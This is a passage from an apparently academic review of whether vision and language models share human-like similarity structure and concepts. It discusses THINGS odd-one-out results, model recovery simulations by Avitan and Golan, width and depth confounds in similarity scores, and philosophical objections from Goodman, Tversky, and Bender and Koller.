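The universal half of the dimensions alone kept most of the full set's advantage over guessing. But the model-specific dimensions mattered just as much to the models' own similarities. When the researchers removed a dimension and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the similarity matrix, the loss was almost unrelated to how universal that dimension was.

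This helps to reconcile the two findings. Vision models share many concepts with one another and with people, but they give about as much weight to model-specific dimensions as to shared ones, and the model-specific dimensions are mostly visual or make no sense to human raters. Training on human judgments seems to shift the weight toward shared dimensions. After AligNet training, average universality rose in eight of nine models, and their accuracy in predicting human choices rose from 48.0 to 57.9 percent.

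A dimension that recurs across models isn't necessarily a human concept. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, and those that shared more predicted human choices better (r = 0.67), although untrained networks averaged only 35.2 percent accuracy. Some of what models share may therefore come from the photographs and the networks' architecture. The researchers also note that most of the models were built for tasks people find useful and that the photographs show everyday objects, both of which could favour human-like dimensions.

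### Feelings, senses and movement

Language models have a different imbalance. GPT-3.5 and Gemini, for example, had far fewer dimensions for colour than people did. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader set of properties on about 4,442 words. It used ratings of single words, which may not predict odd-one-out choices. A model could misjudge how strongly people experience a flower by smell and still pair the flower with a tree whenever people do.

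The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. They covered 18 properties in three domains:

- The non-sensorimotor domain covers how good or bad, exciting, large, concrete or easy to imagine a thing is, how much control the word makes people feel, and how strongly they associate it with men or women.
- The sensory domain covers how much people experience a thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
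- The motor domain covers how much they experience it through actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and ran each model four times. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of properties on which each model's agreement with people was not detectably lower than that between people.

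| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Ratings of separate properties don't show how whole concepts relate to each other. People rate both pasta and roses as strong in smell, for instance, but pasta is more like noodles than like roses. Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare the distances between words within each domain. For the two GPT models, agreement with people was only slightly lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor one, but much lower in the motor domain. For PaLM and Gemini, it was much lower in both the sensory and motor domains, with no clear difference between those domains. The researchers suggest that motor agreement is low because people seldom describe movements in text, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having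 a body.

### Does training on images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. If training on images caused the newer models' improvement, they should have improved most on properties related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each property relates to sight by correlating people's ratings of that property with their ratings of visual experience. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.62 for concreteness, but close to zero for taste and for movements of the torso.

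The gains followed this pattern. A property's relation to sight explained 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 across the 18 properties, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so these percentages don't measure how much of the improvement was caused by images.

Other results in the same paper also suggest that images are only part of the explanation. On taste, the gap between GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people and people's agreement with each other was 2.79 standard deviations. GPT-4's gap was 0.05, although pictures convey little about taste. Gemini had learned from images, but even on visual experience its gap was 1.79 standard deviations, compared with PaLM's 2.10.

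## Does the best score pick out the model most like people?

The best score does not reliably pick out the model most like people, at least when researchers fit a linear probe to each model before scoring it. In simulations where the right answer was known, the wrong model scored highest more than a fifth of the time even with millions of choices, and more than half of the time with 100,000. Some scores also rise with a network's width or depth regardless of what it has learned, which makes large and small models harder to compare.

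After probing, models trained on captions and a very large classifier trained on labels each matched between 60 and 61.5 percent of human choices. Because these models are so different, their similar scores raised the worry that the probe may be hiding differences between them.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows which model is really most like people, so human data can't show whether the highest score identifies it. Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan got round this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* by letting models stand in for people. Their method, called model recovery, works as follows:

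1. Take 20 vision models and fit a linear probe for each one to about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS.
2. Turn each fitted model's similarities into probabilities, and adjust the temperature until its answers vary as much as people's do.
3. Make one model the generator. Draw new random triplets and sample one answer to each from the generator's probabilities.
4. Return all 20 models, including the generator, to their original vectors, and fit a new probe for each to the artificial answers.
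5. Score every model on triplets of objects that played no part in the fitting. The test succeeds if the generator scores highest.

For the second step, Avitan and Golan set the temperature so that the most likely answer had an average probability of 0.678. To get this figure, they had taken 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people, and measured how often one person's choice matched the most popular choice among the others. Leaving out the person's own answer avoids the slight overestimate in the usual noise ceiling.

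The fourth step removes the generator's probe, which produced the answers, so the probe has to be learned again. This is like a real experiment, in which researchers don't know how to transform a model's vectors to match people.

For each of 18 amounts of data, Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations, 30 with each of the 20 models as the generator. Picking a winner at random would be right 5 percent of the time.

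### How often the right model wins

The generator had the best score less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand triplets for fitting, less than half of the time with 100,000, and less than 80 percent of the time even with 4.2 million. Muttenthaler and colleagues had about 433,000 choices for fitting, between the last two amounts.

Adding ten more models, most of them image–text models, lowered the success rate to about 70 percent with the largest amount of data. Avitan and Golan then checked whether the winner at least had the same type of training as the generator. They distinguished supervised, self-supervised and image–text training, so guessing would be right at least a third of the time. The winner had the right type 73.7 percent of the time (a figure caption gives about 72). It had the right type of architecture, of which there were only two, 70.3 percent of the time.

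These rates are barely higher than the rate for finding the exact model, so when the wrong model won, it usually came from a different type of training. An image–text model's top score after probing is therefore not enough to conclude that human similarity works like that model's. The simulations mixed models that differed in many ways at once, so they are weaker evidence about controlled comparisons, such as the gap of almost seven points between ResNet-50s that differed mainly in their training objective.

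### Why the wrong model wins

The errors followed a pattern. CLIP's ResNet-50 often scored best on answers that another model had generated. Four of the 20 models ranked below second place, on average, on answers they had generated themselves.

One possible cause is that models with longer vectors get more adjustable weights in the probe. To test this, Avitan and Golan reduced every model's vectors to 500 principal components, which gave every probe the same 250,000 weights. The success rate didn't improve.

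They then used a regression to find which properties of the models predicted the generator's lead over each rival, and two did. The first is how much fitting a model to human choices changes its similarities, measured as one minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting. The lead tended to be smaller when the generator changed a lot, which made it harder to identify, and larger when the rival changed a lot.

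The second is the generator's effective dimensionality after fitting, or roughly how many directions its vectors spread out in:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four components with equal variance give an ED of 4. If one of the four has 97 percent of the variance and the others have 1 percent each, the ED is 1.06. Generators with a high ED were harder to identify.

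The table shows the two properties for five of the models, and their accuracy on real human choices after fitting. Avitan and Golan report that the test often failed to identify the last three.

| Model | Numbers per picture | Accuracy after fitting | Shift | ED after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 59.6% | 0.17 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 59.3% | 0.21 | 50 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 2,560 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 218 |
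| NASNet-Large | 4,032 | 51.1% | 0.52 | 118 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1,536 | 50.7% | 0.62 | 53 |

A likely explanation is that a generator with a large shift produces answers that match its original vectors poorly, so it has to relearn a complicated transformation from noisy answers about a limited set of objects. Another model whose vectors are already close to the target has less to learn and can better predict answers about new objects.

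This also suggests a fairly innocent reason for CLIP's false wins. Every generator had first learned to imitate people, so all of the artificial answers resembled human ones to some degree. CLIP's ResNet-50 had the smallest shift of the 20 models, so it was already the closest to its fitted version. Its high score on human choices may well reflect a real similarity to people, but a narrow lead over another model would be weak evidence that CLIP was the more humanlike of the two.

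Parameter count had no detectable effect on which models the test confused, but with only 20 models, the regression could easily have missed a moderate one. In a second version with another measure of dimensionality, generators with longer vectors were harder to identify.

### Predicting well or telling models apart

Restricting the probe makes models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people. Avitan and Golan compared probes with several levels of flexibility. The averages and gaps below come from their scores for the 20 models on real human choices. The number of weights is for a model that represents each picture with 1,024 numbers.

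| What the probe can do | Weights | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| Stretch or shrink each number | 1,024 | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| Mix the numbers into 30 new ones | 30,720 | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Mix them freely | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

Mixing raises the average by more than 12 points over no fitting and roughly halves the gap between the best and worst models. It also makes the models' similarities more alike, since the correlations between different models' distances were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards. Most of the benefit for prediction doesn't require a full matrix, because using 30 new numbers works as well as using 1,024.

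There are still good reasons to fit models to human data. Even a model that processed pictures much as people do probably wouldn't weight every feature exactly as they do, and people's own weights differ. For some practical uses, such as brain–computer interfaces, accurate predictions are enough. But researchers make a mistake when they assume that the model that best predicts people's judgments also best explains them.

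Avitan and Golan recommend running recovery simulations alongside real comparisons, and suggest three changes to the test. Researchers could choose pictures on which the models disagree, or pictures unlike those used for fitting. They could limit the probe, for instance by allowing only as much adjustment as it takes to turn one person's judgments into another's. Or they could build models whose similarities are close to people's before any fitting.

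Testing models only on triplets where they disagree could require far less data. Suppose two models give different answers on only 5 percent of triplets, and on those, one matches people 45 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. It takes about 320 such triplets to distinguish the models with reasonable confidence. A random sample would need about 6,400 triplets to include that many, and the other 6,080 would not help distinguish the models, because both give the same answer on them.

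Real comparisons are harder than the simulations in one way. In each simulation, one of the 20 candidates had produced the answers, but no candidate in a real experiment is a human mind. The exact success rates also depend on the set of models and apply only to this task.

### Width, depth and family

Avitan and Golan used the largest public version of each model, so their simulations don't test comparisons between sizes. Three other problems affect those comparisons more directly.

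The first is width, the number of values in a model's vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with width even when two networks have nothing in common. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in two sets of vectors. With a limited number of objects, any two columns of random numbers will correlate a little by chance, and wide networks have many more pairs of columns. For two networks that produce unrelated random vectors of width d for n objects, their analysis implies an expected score of roughly

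CKA ≈ d / (d + n − 1)

With 1,001 objects, this is 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.50 for a width of 1,000. Neither network has learned anything.

The main scores in odd-one-out research largely avoid this problem. Unrelated vectors match a third of human choices whatever their width, and Gröger and colleagues found that RSA also stays near zero for such vectors. Studdiford and colleagues did use CKA, but on fitted points that had 30 dimensions for every language model, so this problem can't explain the link they found between layer width and agreement.

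A linear probe is less reliable because it gives wide models many more weights to adjust. But nothing in the table of five models suggests that width alone produces a high score. NASNet-Large has four times as many numbers per picture as CLIP's ResNet-50 but scores eight points lower.

The second problem is that researchers often score every layer and report the best, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. Suppose that the true agreement with people is 0.40 for every layer of two models, but chance moves each measured score by about 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best of 12 layers would score 0.43 on average and the best of 80 would score 0.45. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real advantage is smaller.

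Using the same layer in every model isn't a good solution either, because it would suit some families better than others. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement with people rose almost steadily through the layers of OpenELM-1.1B but had two peaks in Gemma-2-2B. It is safer to choose the layer with one set of objects and score it with another, as Mehta and Bonner did. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) describes a version of this for brain recordings, in which different parts of the data take turns being used to choose the layer. For most of the audio models in that comparison, the same layer was chosen each time, so luck probably played only a small part.

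The third problem is that models from the same family are not independent evidence. Qian and colleagues compared 43 image classifiers and found that models from the same family sorted pictures much more similarly than models from different families did. Ten versions of ResNet therefore provide less evidence than ten unrelated models.

Models from the same family are not independent, which can make a correlation look more certain than it is. Among the 77 language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, the correlation between parameter count and agreement with people was 0.45. If all 77 models were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.61. In the extreme case where each of the 11 families counted as a single model, it would run from −0.21 to 0.83. The correct interval lies between these two, since models in a family differ in size. Studdiford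 and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for family in their joint regression.

Width and the choice of layer tend to favour large models, so they can't explain the cases where size made no difference. They matter more for small gains, and the choice of layer doesn't matter when models answer in words.

### Do effects of size survive recalibration?

When models are compared with one another, some effects of size remain, while others shrink by half or disappear. These comparisons concern the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models become more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

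Gröger and colleagues correct for width with the same kind of shuffling and rescaling used in the comparison of 162 vision models. Here τ is the value that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaling sets it to zero. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.56 if τ is 0.10, but only 0.20 if τ is 0.50.

To correct for depth, the researchers apply the same shuffle to all of a model's layers, pick the best layer again, and use these best shuffled scores to set τ. If they corrected each layer separately and then picked the best, deep models would keep some of their advantage.

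The study applied the method to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version with less built-in bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (smaller set of pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
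| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last score is the share of each item's ten closest items that are the same in both models. By chance this would be about 1 percent, however wide the models are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly match in which items are close neighbours, but not in the overall arrangement or exact distances.

Two later papers dispute parts of this account. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend in shared neighbours becomes much weaker with about a million items instead of 1,024. The ten nearest items make up about 0.001 percent of the larger set rather than 1 percent, so the test requires agreement on much finer distinctions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Their neighbour scores are local and depend only on which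 items are related, while their global scores also depend on numerical distances. When the paper separates the two differences, models converge on broad relations as well as local ones, and the convergence weakens as the test requires closer numerical agreement.

That distinction matters for the odd-one-out task, which depends on the order of similarities rather than their exact size. The task also mostly tests broad relations. If we count two THINGS objects as neighbours when at least one is among the other's ten nearest, only about 2 or 3 percent of random triplets contain a pair of neighbours. So larger models could become much better at identifying close neighbours while hardly improving their odd-one-out accuracy. But these papers compare models with other models, and two models can become more alike without becoming more like people.

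### Brain recordings and reading times

The strongest evidence that width can create a false effect of size comes from brain recordings and reading times, not from similarity judgments. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) first used regressions to predict people's responses to a text from the vectors of 25 trained language models with up to 66 billion parameters. Larger models' vectors gave better predictions on three of the five datasets.

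They then did the same with Pythia, a family of models available both before and after training. Among the untrained models, whose weights were random, the larger ones still predicted better on four of the five datasets. Larger models produce longer vectors, which give the regression more predictors, and even a random network's vectors contain some information about the preceding words.

Next, Lin and colleagues measured how much training had added by subtracting each untrained model's score from that of its trained version, at four depths in each model and for each of the five datasets. In 14 of these 20 comparisons, training added significantly less in larger models. On three of the datasets, its contribution fell to zero.

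Untrained models would be a useful baseline for odd-one-out probes too, but the effect may well be smaller there. A random network can pick up the order of words in a text, which also affects how people read them, but the objects in THINGS have no order to pick up. Without a probe, untrained vision networks did barely better than guessing.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that larger models tend to match the brain better, though they note the conflicting result from Lin and colleagues. Of these studies, 22 fitted a linear mapping from model to brain, so many could have the same problem with width.

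*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports an effect of size within single model families. Comparing models within a family removes many differences in training data and design, but larger models are usually also wider and deeper, so the problems of width and depth remain. Size correlated with the match to brain activity at 0.90 across five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 across six Qwen 2.5 models, although the second figure depends heavily on the two largest. The pattern also differs from that for similarity judgments. In Gemma 3, the match to brain activity rose with every increase in size, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but the instruction-tuned models' answers about THINGS objects hardly came closer to people's beyond 4 billion.

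## Does agreement on similarity show that a model shares human concepts?

Agreement on similarity is some evidence that a model shares human concepts, but it doesn't establish it. The inference from one to the other runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's similarity matrix matches people's.
2. A concept is at least partly fixed by its relations to other concepts.
3. So, to that extent, the model has the concepts people have.

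Odd-one-out tests provide evidence about the first premise. The second premise comes from philosophy and cognitive science. Most objections are either to that premise or to how much is inferred from it.

### The case for shared concepts

The second premise is easy to accept for vectors, because only the relations between them carry information. If we train the same network twice from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but it will still lie close to "dog" and far from "candelabra".

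The similarities between vectors can even reveal what each vector stands for. Suppose one system has similarities of 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.15 for dog and candelabra, and 0.10 for cat and candelabra. A second system has three unlabelled vectors, with similarities of 0.75 for A and B, 0.20 for B and C, and 0.05 for A and C. Only one of the six ways to match the letters to the names puts the similarities in the same order, with A as the cat, B as the dog and C as the candelabra.

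*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) collects results of this kind. In one experiment, a program had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing their similarities to known concepts. It was right about 80 percent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 percent with 83, against 50 percent for guessing. In another, researchers matched a vision model's vectors to a language model's without any paired examples. Using this match, they classified pictures into ten classes with 51.1 percent accuracy, against 10 percent for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that independently trained systems for text, pictures, sound and brain signals share a common structure, which they call the representational alignment hypothesis.

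They distinguish it from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which they read as also claiming that the shared structure represents reality at its most fundamental. They reject that further claim. The word "dragon", for example, has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including words for serpents and monsters, although dragons don't exist. In their explanation, things that occur together in human experience also occur together in the texts, photographs and recordings that people make, and models pick up these patterns.

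The evidence is uneven. The results that Ramidi and Scharp cite include correlations of only 0.057 and 0.086 between word vectors and electrical brain responses, though such recordings are very noisy. Models also seem to agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies that the distances should match too.

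A good match on similarity can also leave open which concept each of the model's vectors represents. The invented model that only separates living from nonliving things matched people well on the cat, dog, candelabra and table. But swapping its cat and dog vectors, or its candelabra and table vectors, leaves all the similarities unchanged, and so does swapping one pair with the other. As a result, eight of the 24 ways to assign the four names to its vectors fit equally well, including some that label the cat's vector "table". Similarities have to match in much finer detail than this to determine the concepts.

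### Similar in what respect?

Calling two things similar means little until we say in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this objection in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020).

The problem arises even with a single triplet. Suppose that every possible grouping of a cat, a dog and a candelabra counts as a property. The cat and the dog then share two properties, because both belong to the group of just those two and to the group of all three. Each of the other two pairs also shares two properties, so picking an odd one out requires first deciding which properties count.

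*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993), the main psychological reply, accepts that the weight of a feature varies with the task and the objects, but argues that the process of comparison itself systematically determines which respects matter. The THINGS data support this argument, because participants agreed far more often than they would have if they had picked respects arbitrarily, even though nobody told them what should count as odd.

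People and models could still judge similarity by the same property by default, yet disagree when asked to judge by another. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the names of 46 roughly round objects, 25 manufactured and 21 fruits or vegetables. Both groups covered about the same range of sizes, so size and kind were nearly independent. The researchers asked three language models which of two objects was more like a third, either in general, in kind or in size. They used the answers to represent the objects as points, with more similar objects closer together, and correlated these with points fitted to people's judgments of kind and size.

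| Model | General question, human kind | General question, human size | Asked about kind, human kind | Asked about size, human size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

When the question didn't specify how to compare the objects, the models judged mostly by kind. When it specified size, only the largest model came closer to people's size judgments, and Qwen moved further away. A high score on a general similarity question is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare the same objects as people do in another respect, such as size.

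### Direction and context

Human similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. In the psychologist Amos Tversky's best-known example, from 1977, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky explained this by counting features:

s(a,b) = θ f(shared) − α f(only a) − β f(only b)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose that the shared features are worth 5, North Korea's own features 1 and China's own features 4. With θ at 1, α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, the first-named country's own features count for more than the second's. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 0.8 − 0.8, or 3.4, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2, or 1.6.

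People may judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A. The similarity matrices used to compare models with people can't represent this asymmetry because they have only one value per pair. The odd-one-out task can't reveal it either, because its choices don't specify a direction of comparison. A model could therefore match every human choice in THINGS and have none of the asymmetries in human judgment.

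Tversky also argued that similarity depends on what else is present. When people chose the country most like Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, they tended to choose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they tended to choose Hungary. He suggested that the new option changed which features people used to group the countries. Later evidence supports the result better than this explanation. Norway may instead draw choices away from Sweden, which it resembles. The entry *Features of similarity* from FORRT, a group that tracks replications, lists a 2014 attempt by Evers and Lakens. They found an average effect of 4.75 percent, but only 0.41 percent, indistinguishable from zero, after they controlled for this possibility.

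Other evidence of context effects is harder to explain away. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found cases in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed set of similarities can produce this cycle, because the target's similarity to A would have to be greater than itself.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* builds context into a model. The paper uses data from people who saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned each answer into six triplets, each with the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones. The rejected picture counts as the odd one out and the central picture as the context. The similarity of pictures i and j in context c is

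S(i,j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where x_i and x_j are the pictures' vectors after a learned linear transformation. A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context picture, and A_c determines which directions in the vectors count for more. In one triplet, a version of the model without context paired a canoe with a horse-drawn cart, since both are vehicles, and left out a dog. With a deer as the context, people left out the canoe, and so did the full model, presumably because the cart picture contains a horse.

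Adding context raised accuracy by 7.9 to 9.2 percentage points across six vision models, compared with the version that had only the learned transformation. The best model reached 68.7 percent. But this gain probably overstates how much context changes similarity. The participants compared each picture with the central one and never judged the triplets themselves. The version without context didn't receive the central picture, so it couldn't make that comparison. A fairer baseline would use fixed similarities to the central picture and choose as the odd one out whichever of the three is least like it. The similarities adjusted for context are also still symmetric, so the model can't capture Tversky's asymmetries.

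These objections give reason to doubt that a single matrix can describe human similarity, but they don't show that models lack flexible concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that vectors from the language model LLaMA3-70B could predict how people rate the members of a category on particular features, across 52 combinations of category and feature. These ratings depend on the feature, so one overall similarity score per pair could not produce them.

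### The same relations, but a different meaning or use

Two systems' representations could be related to one another in the same way but refer to different things, or to nothing. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem with an imaginary octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't know what "coconut" means because it has never seen one.

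Ramidi and Scharp reply that with a camera, the octopus could work out which words go with which things. It could turn pictures into vectors and search for a transformation that lines them up with the vectors for words. If the two sets of vectors match closely enough in structure, nobody would have to tell it which word goes with which picture. This is a good reply to the claim that text can never be enough to learn from. But the octopus needs the camera, so the relations among the words do not connect them to coconuts by themselves.

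Ramidi and Scharp explain meaning by history as well as structure. On their account, a representation is about dogs because dogs helped produce it in the right way, for instance through people who photographed or described them. If so, matching similarities are at best a sign of shared meaning, and the dragon example shows that similarities can match even when the word refers to nothing.

Systems can also agree on which things are similar but use that information differently. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 520 adults learned invented words from pictures and then chose which other pictures the words applied to. People almost never extended a word to other kinds of animal after seeing it applied to three Dalmatians, but they usually did after seeing it applied to three different animals. Across all the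 words, they chose such distant items 1.1 percent of the time after narrow examples and 77.5 percent after broad ones.

Vera compared these choices with distances in eight trained vision models, all of which agreed with human similarity data to some extent. The distances partly predicted people's choices. But simple artificial learners that accepted every picture within a fixed distance of the examples' average responded less than people did to how varied the examples were. When the examples went from narrow to broad, the share of pictures accepted rose by 76.4 percentage points for people and by at most 66.7 for any learner.

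That gap is about one picture out of the 12 to choose from, and this comparison was exploratory. A different rule might also produce human-like choices from the same vectors, such as one based on how likely it is that all three examples would be Dalmatians if the word meant "animal". Still, a person's concept includes both the distances and the rule for applying it, and similarity tests measure only the distances. People and a model can also make the same choice because of different properties, as people and VGG-16 often did.

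### Agreement inherited from people

Language models learn from what people write, so they may agree with people because they have picked up human judgments from text. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) found human-like arrangements of colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions in the vectors of language models. These arrangements must come largely from descriptions by people who can see, hear and taste.

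A model can borrow a concept from people and still have it. Most people know about submarines and glaciers mainly from what others have said or shown them, and we don't deny that they have the concepts. But the objection does weaken the idea that agreement is independent confirmation. If one witness tells a story because she heard it from another, her account adds little to our confidence in the story, even if she now knows it well. Similarly, a language model's agreement with people is weak evidence that any intelligent system would divide the world as people do.

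Vision models trained without captions are better evidence of independence, since DINOv2 matched about 60 percent of human choices after a fitted transformation. But people shape photographs too. Ramidi and Scharp point out that cameras record roughly the wavelengths people can see, usually from human eye level, and that compression discards details people tend not to notice. The training methods may also contribute, since many training objectives push vectors into similar arrangements. Ramidi and Scharp suggest training models on pictures, sounds and text from a simulated world whose true structure is known. Researchers could then change one source at a time and see when the shared structure breaks down.

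### Whose concepts?

The human judgments are averaged over thousands of online workers, and the average may not describe any one of them. Suppose that 60 percent of people group objects by kind and 40 percent by colour. Given a strawberry, a lime and a fire engine, the first group picks the fire engine as the odd one out and the second picks the lime. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 matches the average exactly, even though no individual chooses between them with those probabilities. This matters for THINGS because much of the disagreement in its human judgments seems to come from stable differences between people.

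Averages are still useful if most people share a core of similar concepts, and there is some evidence that they do, even across languages. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared the similarities among 30 items (15 reptiles and amphibians, and 15 tools) in three sets of human data. For the first set, Belgian students listed the features of each item in Dutch. For the second, American workers chose which of two items was more like a third. For the last, other American workers rated the similarity of pairs from one to seven.

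| Human tasks compared | Variance shared |
|---|---|
| Belgian feature lists, American triplets | 96% |
| Belgian feature lists, American ratings | 84% |
| American triplets, American ratings | 72% |

The closest match was between the two countries, and the weakest was between two tasks in the same country. For these items, the task apparently mattered more than language or culture. But the comparison covers only 30 concepts and two wealthy Western countries, and much of the structure comes from distinctions any group of people would make, such as separating snakes from hammers. Differences might well be larger for foods, clothes and religious objects. Ramidi and Scharp propose testing whether models trained on data from very different cultures learn the same relations.

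### Does a model's structure hold across tasks?

Suresh and colleagues also gave the three tasks to GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. If a system uses the same concepts in every task, its answers should imply much the same similarities each time. GPT-3's feature lists and triplet choices shared 72 percent of their variance, compared with 96 percent for people. Its ratings shared less than half of their variance with either the lists or the choices. The researchers concluded that people have a stable conceptual core and that language models may not.

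Comparing GPT-3 with people suggests a narrower conclusion. The table shows the share of the variance that each GPT-3 structure explained in each human structure.

| | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| GPT-3 triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-3 ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Most of the trouble comes from the ratings. GPT-3's feature lists explained more of the human ratings than its own ratings did, so the model evidently had information that its ratings didn't reflect. This seems to be at least partly because the model had difficulty with the rating task, as with the small models whose vectors matched human judgments better than their answers did. Asking models to reason step by step brought their responses closer to people's, but it made responses more consistent across tasks in only some of the models.

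Newer models handle ratings better, judging by GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in Ogg and Wolmetz's test. There are other signs of consistency across tasks. The LLaMA3-70B vectors that predicted ratings of particular features also predicted both similarity ratings and THINGS choices better than older word vectors did. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) compared feature lists produced with the help of language models to lists made by people alone, using triplets chosen to distinguish between the two. People's majority choices fitted the AI-enhanced lists better. Perhaps the models supplied obvious features that people leave out.

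Neither result shows that a single model now gives consistent answers across tasks. In the closest recent test, by Schiekiera and colleagues, eight models' forced choices reflected their internal vectors much better than their free associations did. The researchers attribute this gap to the data, so it may not mean that the models lack a stable core. A free association can be any word, so two nouns share few responses and the estimate of their similarity is noisy. People's free associations are scattered in the same way, so judging the models fairly would require the same analysis of human answers.

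### Evidence that would support a stronger claim

A good start would be to update the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, giving current models and several groups of people the same few hundred objects in every task. The tasks should include comparing objects in a named respect and comparing them in both directions (how similar A is to B, and B to A). If a model has human concepts, its answers should change between tasks in the same places as people's answers do.

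Models should also be uncertain where people disagree. Testing this requires many answers per triplet, which most of THINGS lacks. The word triplets used by Linhardt and colleagues have at least 17 judgments each, from a pool of 1,322 people. On these, the models' vectors reflected human disagreement only weakly. But even 17 answers give only a rough measure of disagreement. If the true split is 70 to 30, the measured gap between the two options should be 40 points, but chance alone will put it below 18 or above 62 more than 40 percent of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore not reach a correlation of 1. Repeated answers from the same individuals would allow a harder test, which is whether a model can learn how one person judges some triplets and predict that person's answers to others.

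If a model shares human concepts, it should also agree with people about new objects. Researchers already test fitted models on objects left out of the fitting, but when those objects are chosen at random, similar ones remain in the fitting data, so a model tested on lemons may have been fitted on limes. Leaving out all fruit, or using invented objects, would be a harder test. Even then, good predictions alone would not identify the right model, because the wrong model often predicts best in model recovery simulations.

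The most direct evidence would come from changing a model's internal activity and observing whether its judgments change as expected. Studdiford and colleagues tried three ways of making models judge by size or kind without asking them to. One copied activity from a prompt with examples of the task into a prompt without them. Another added the average difference in activity between two sets of examples. The third strengthened individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity down into simpler parts. Models were less accurate with all three methods than with a plain instruction. For kind, their correlations with people ranged from 0.26 to 0.66 with these methods, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 with the instruction. The interventions may have been too crude to reach the models' internal representations of size or kind, so these results don't show that the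 models have none.

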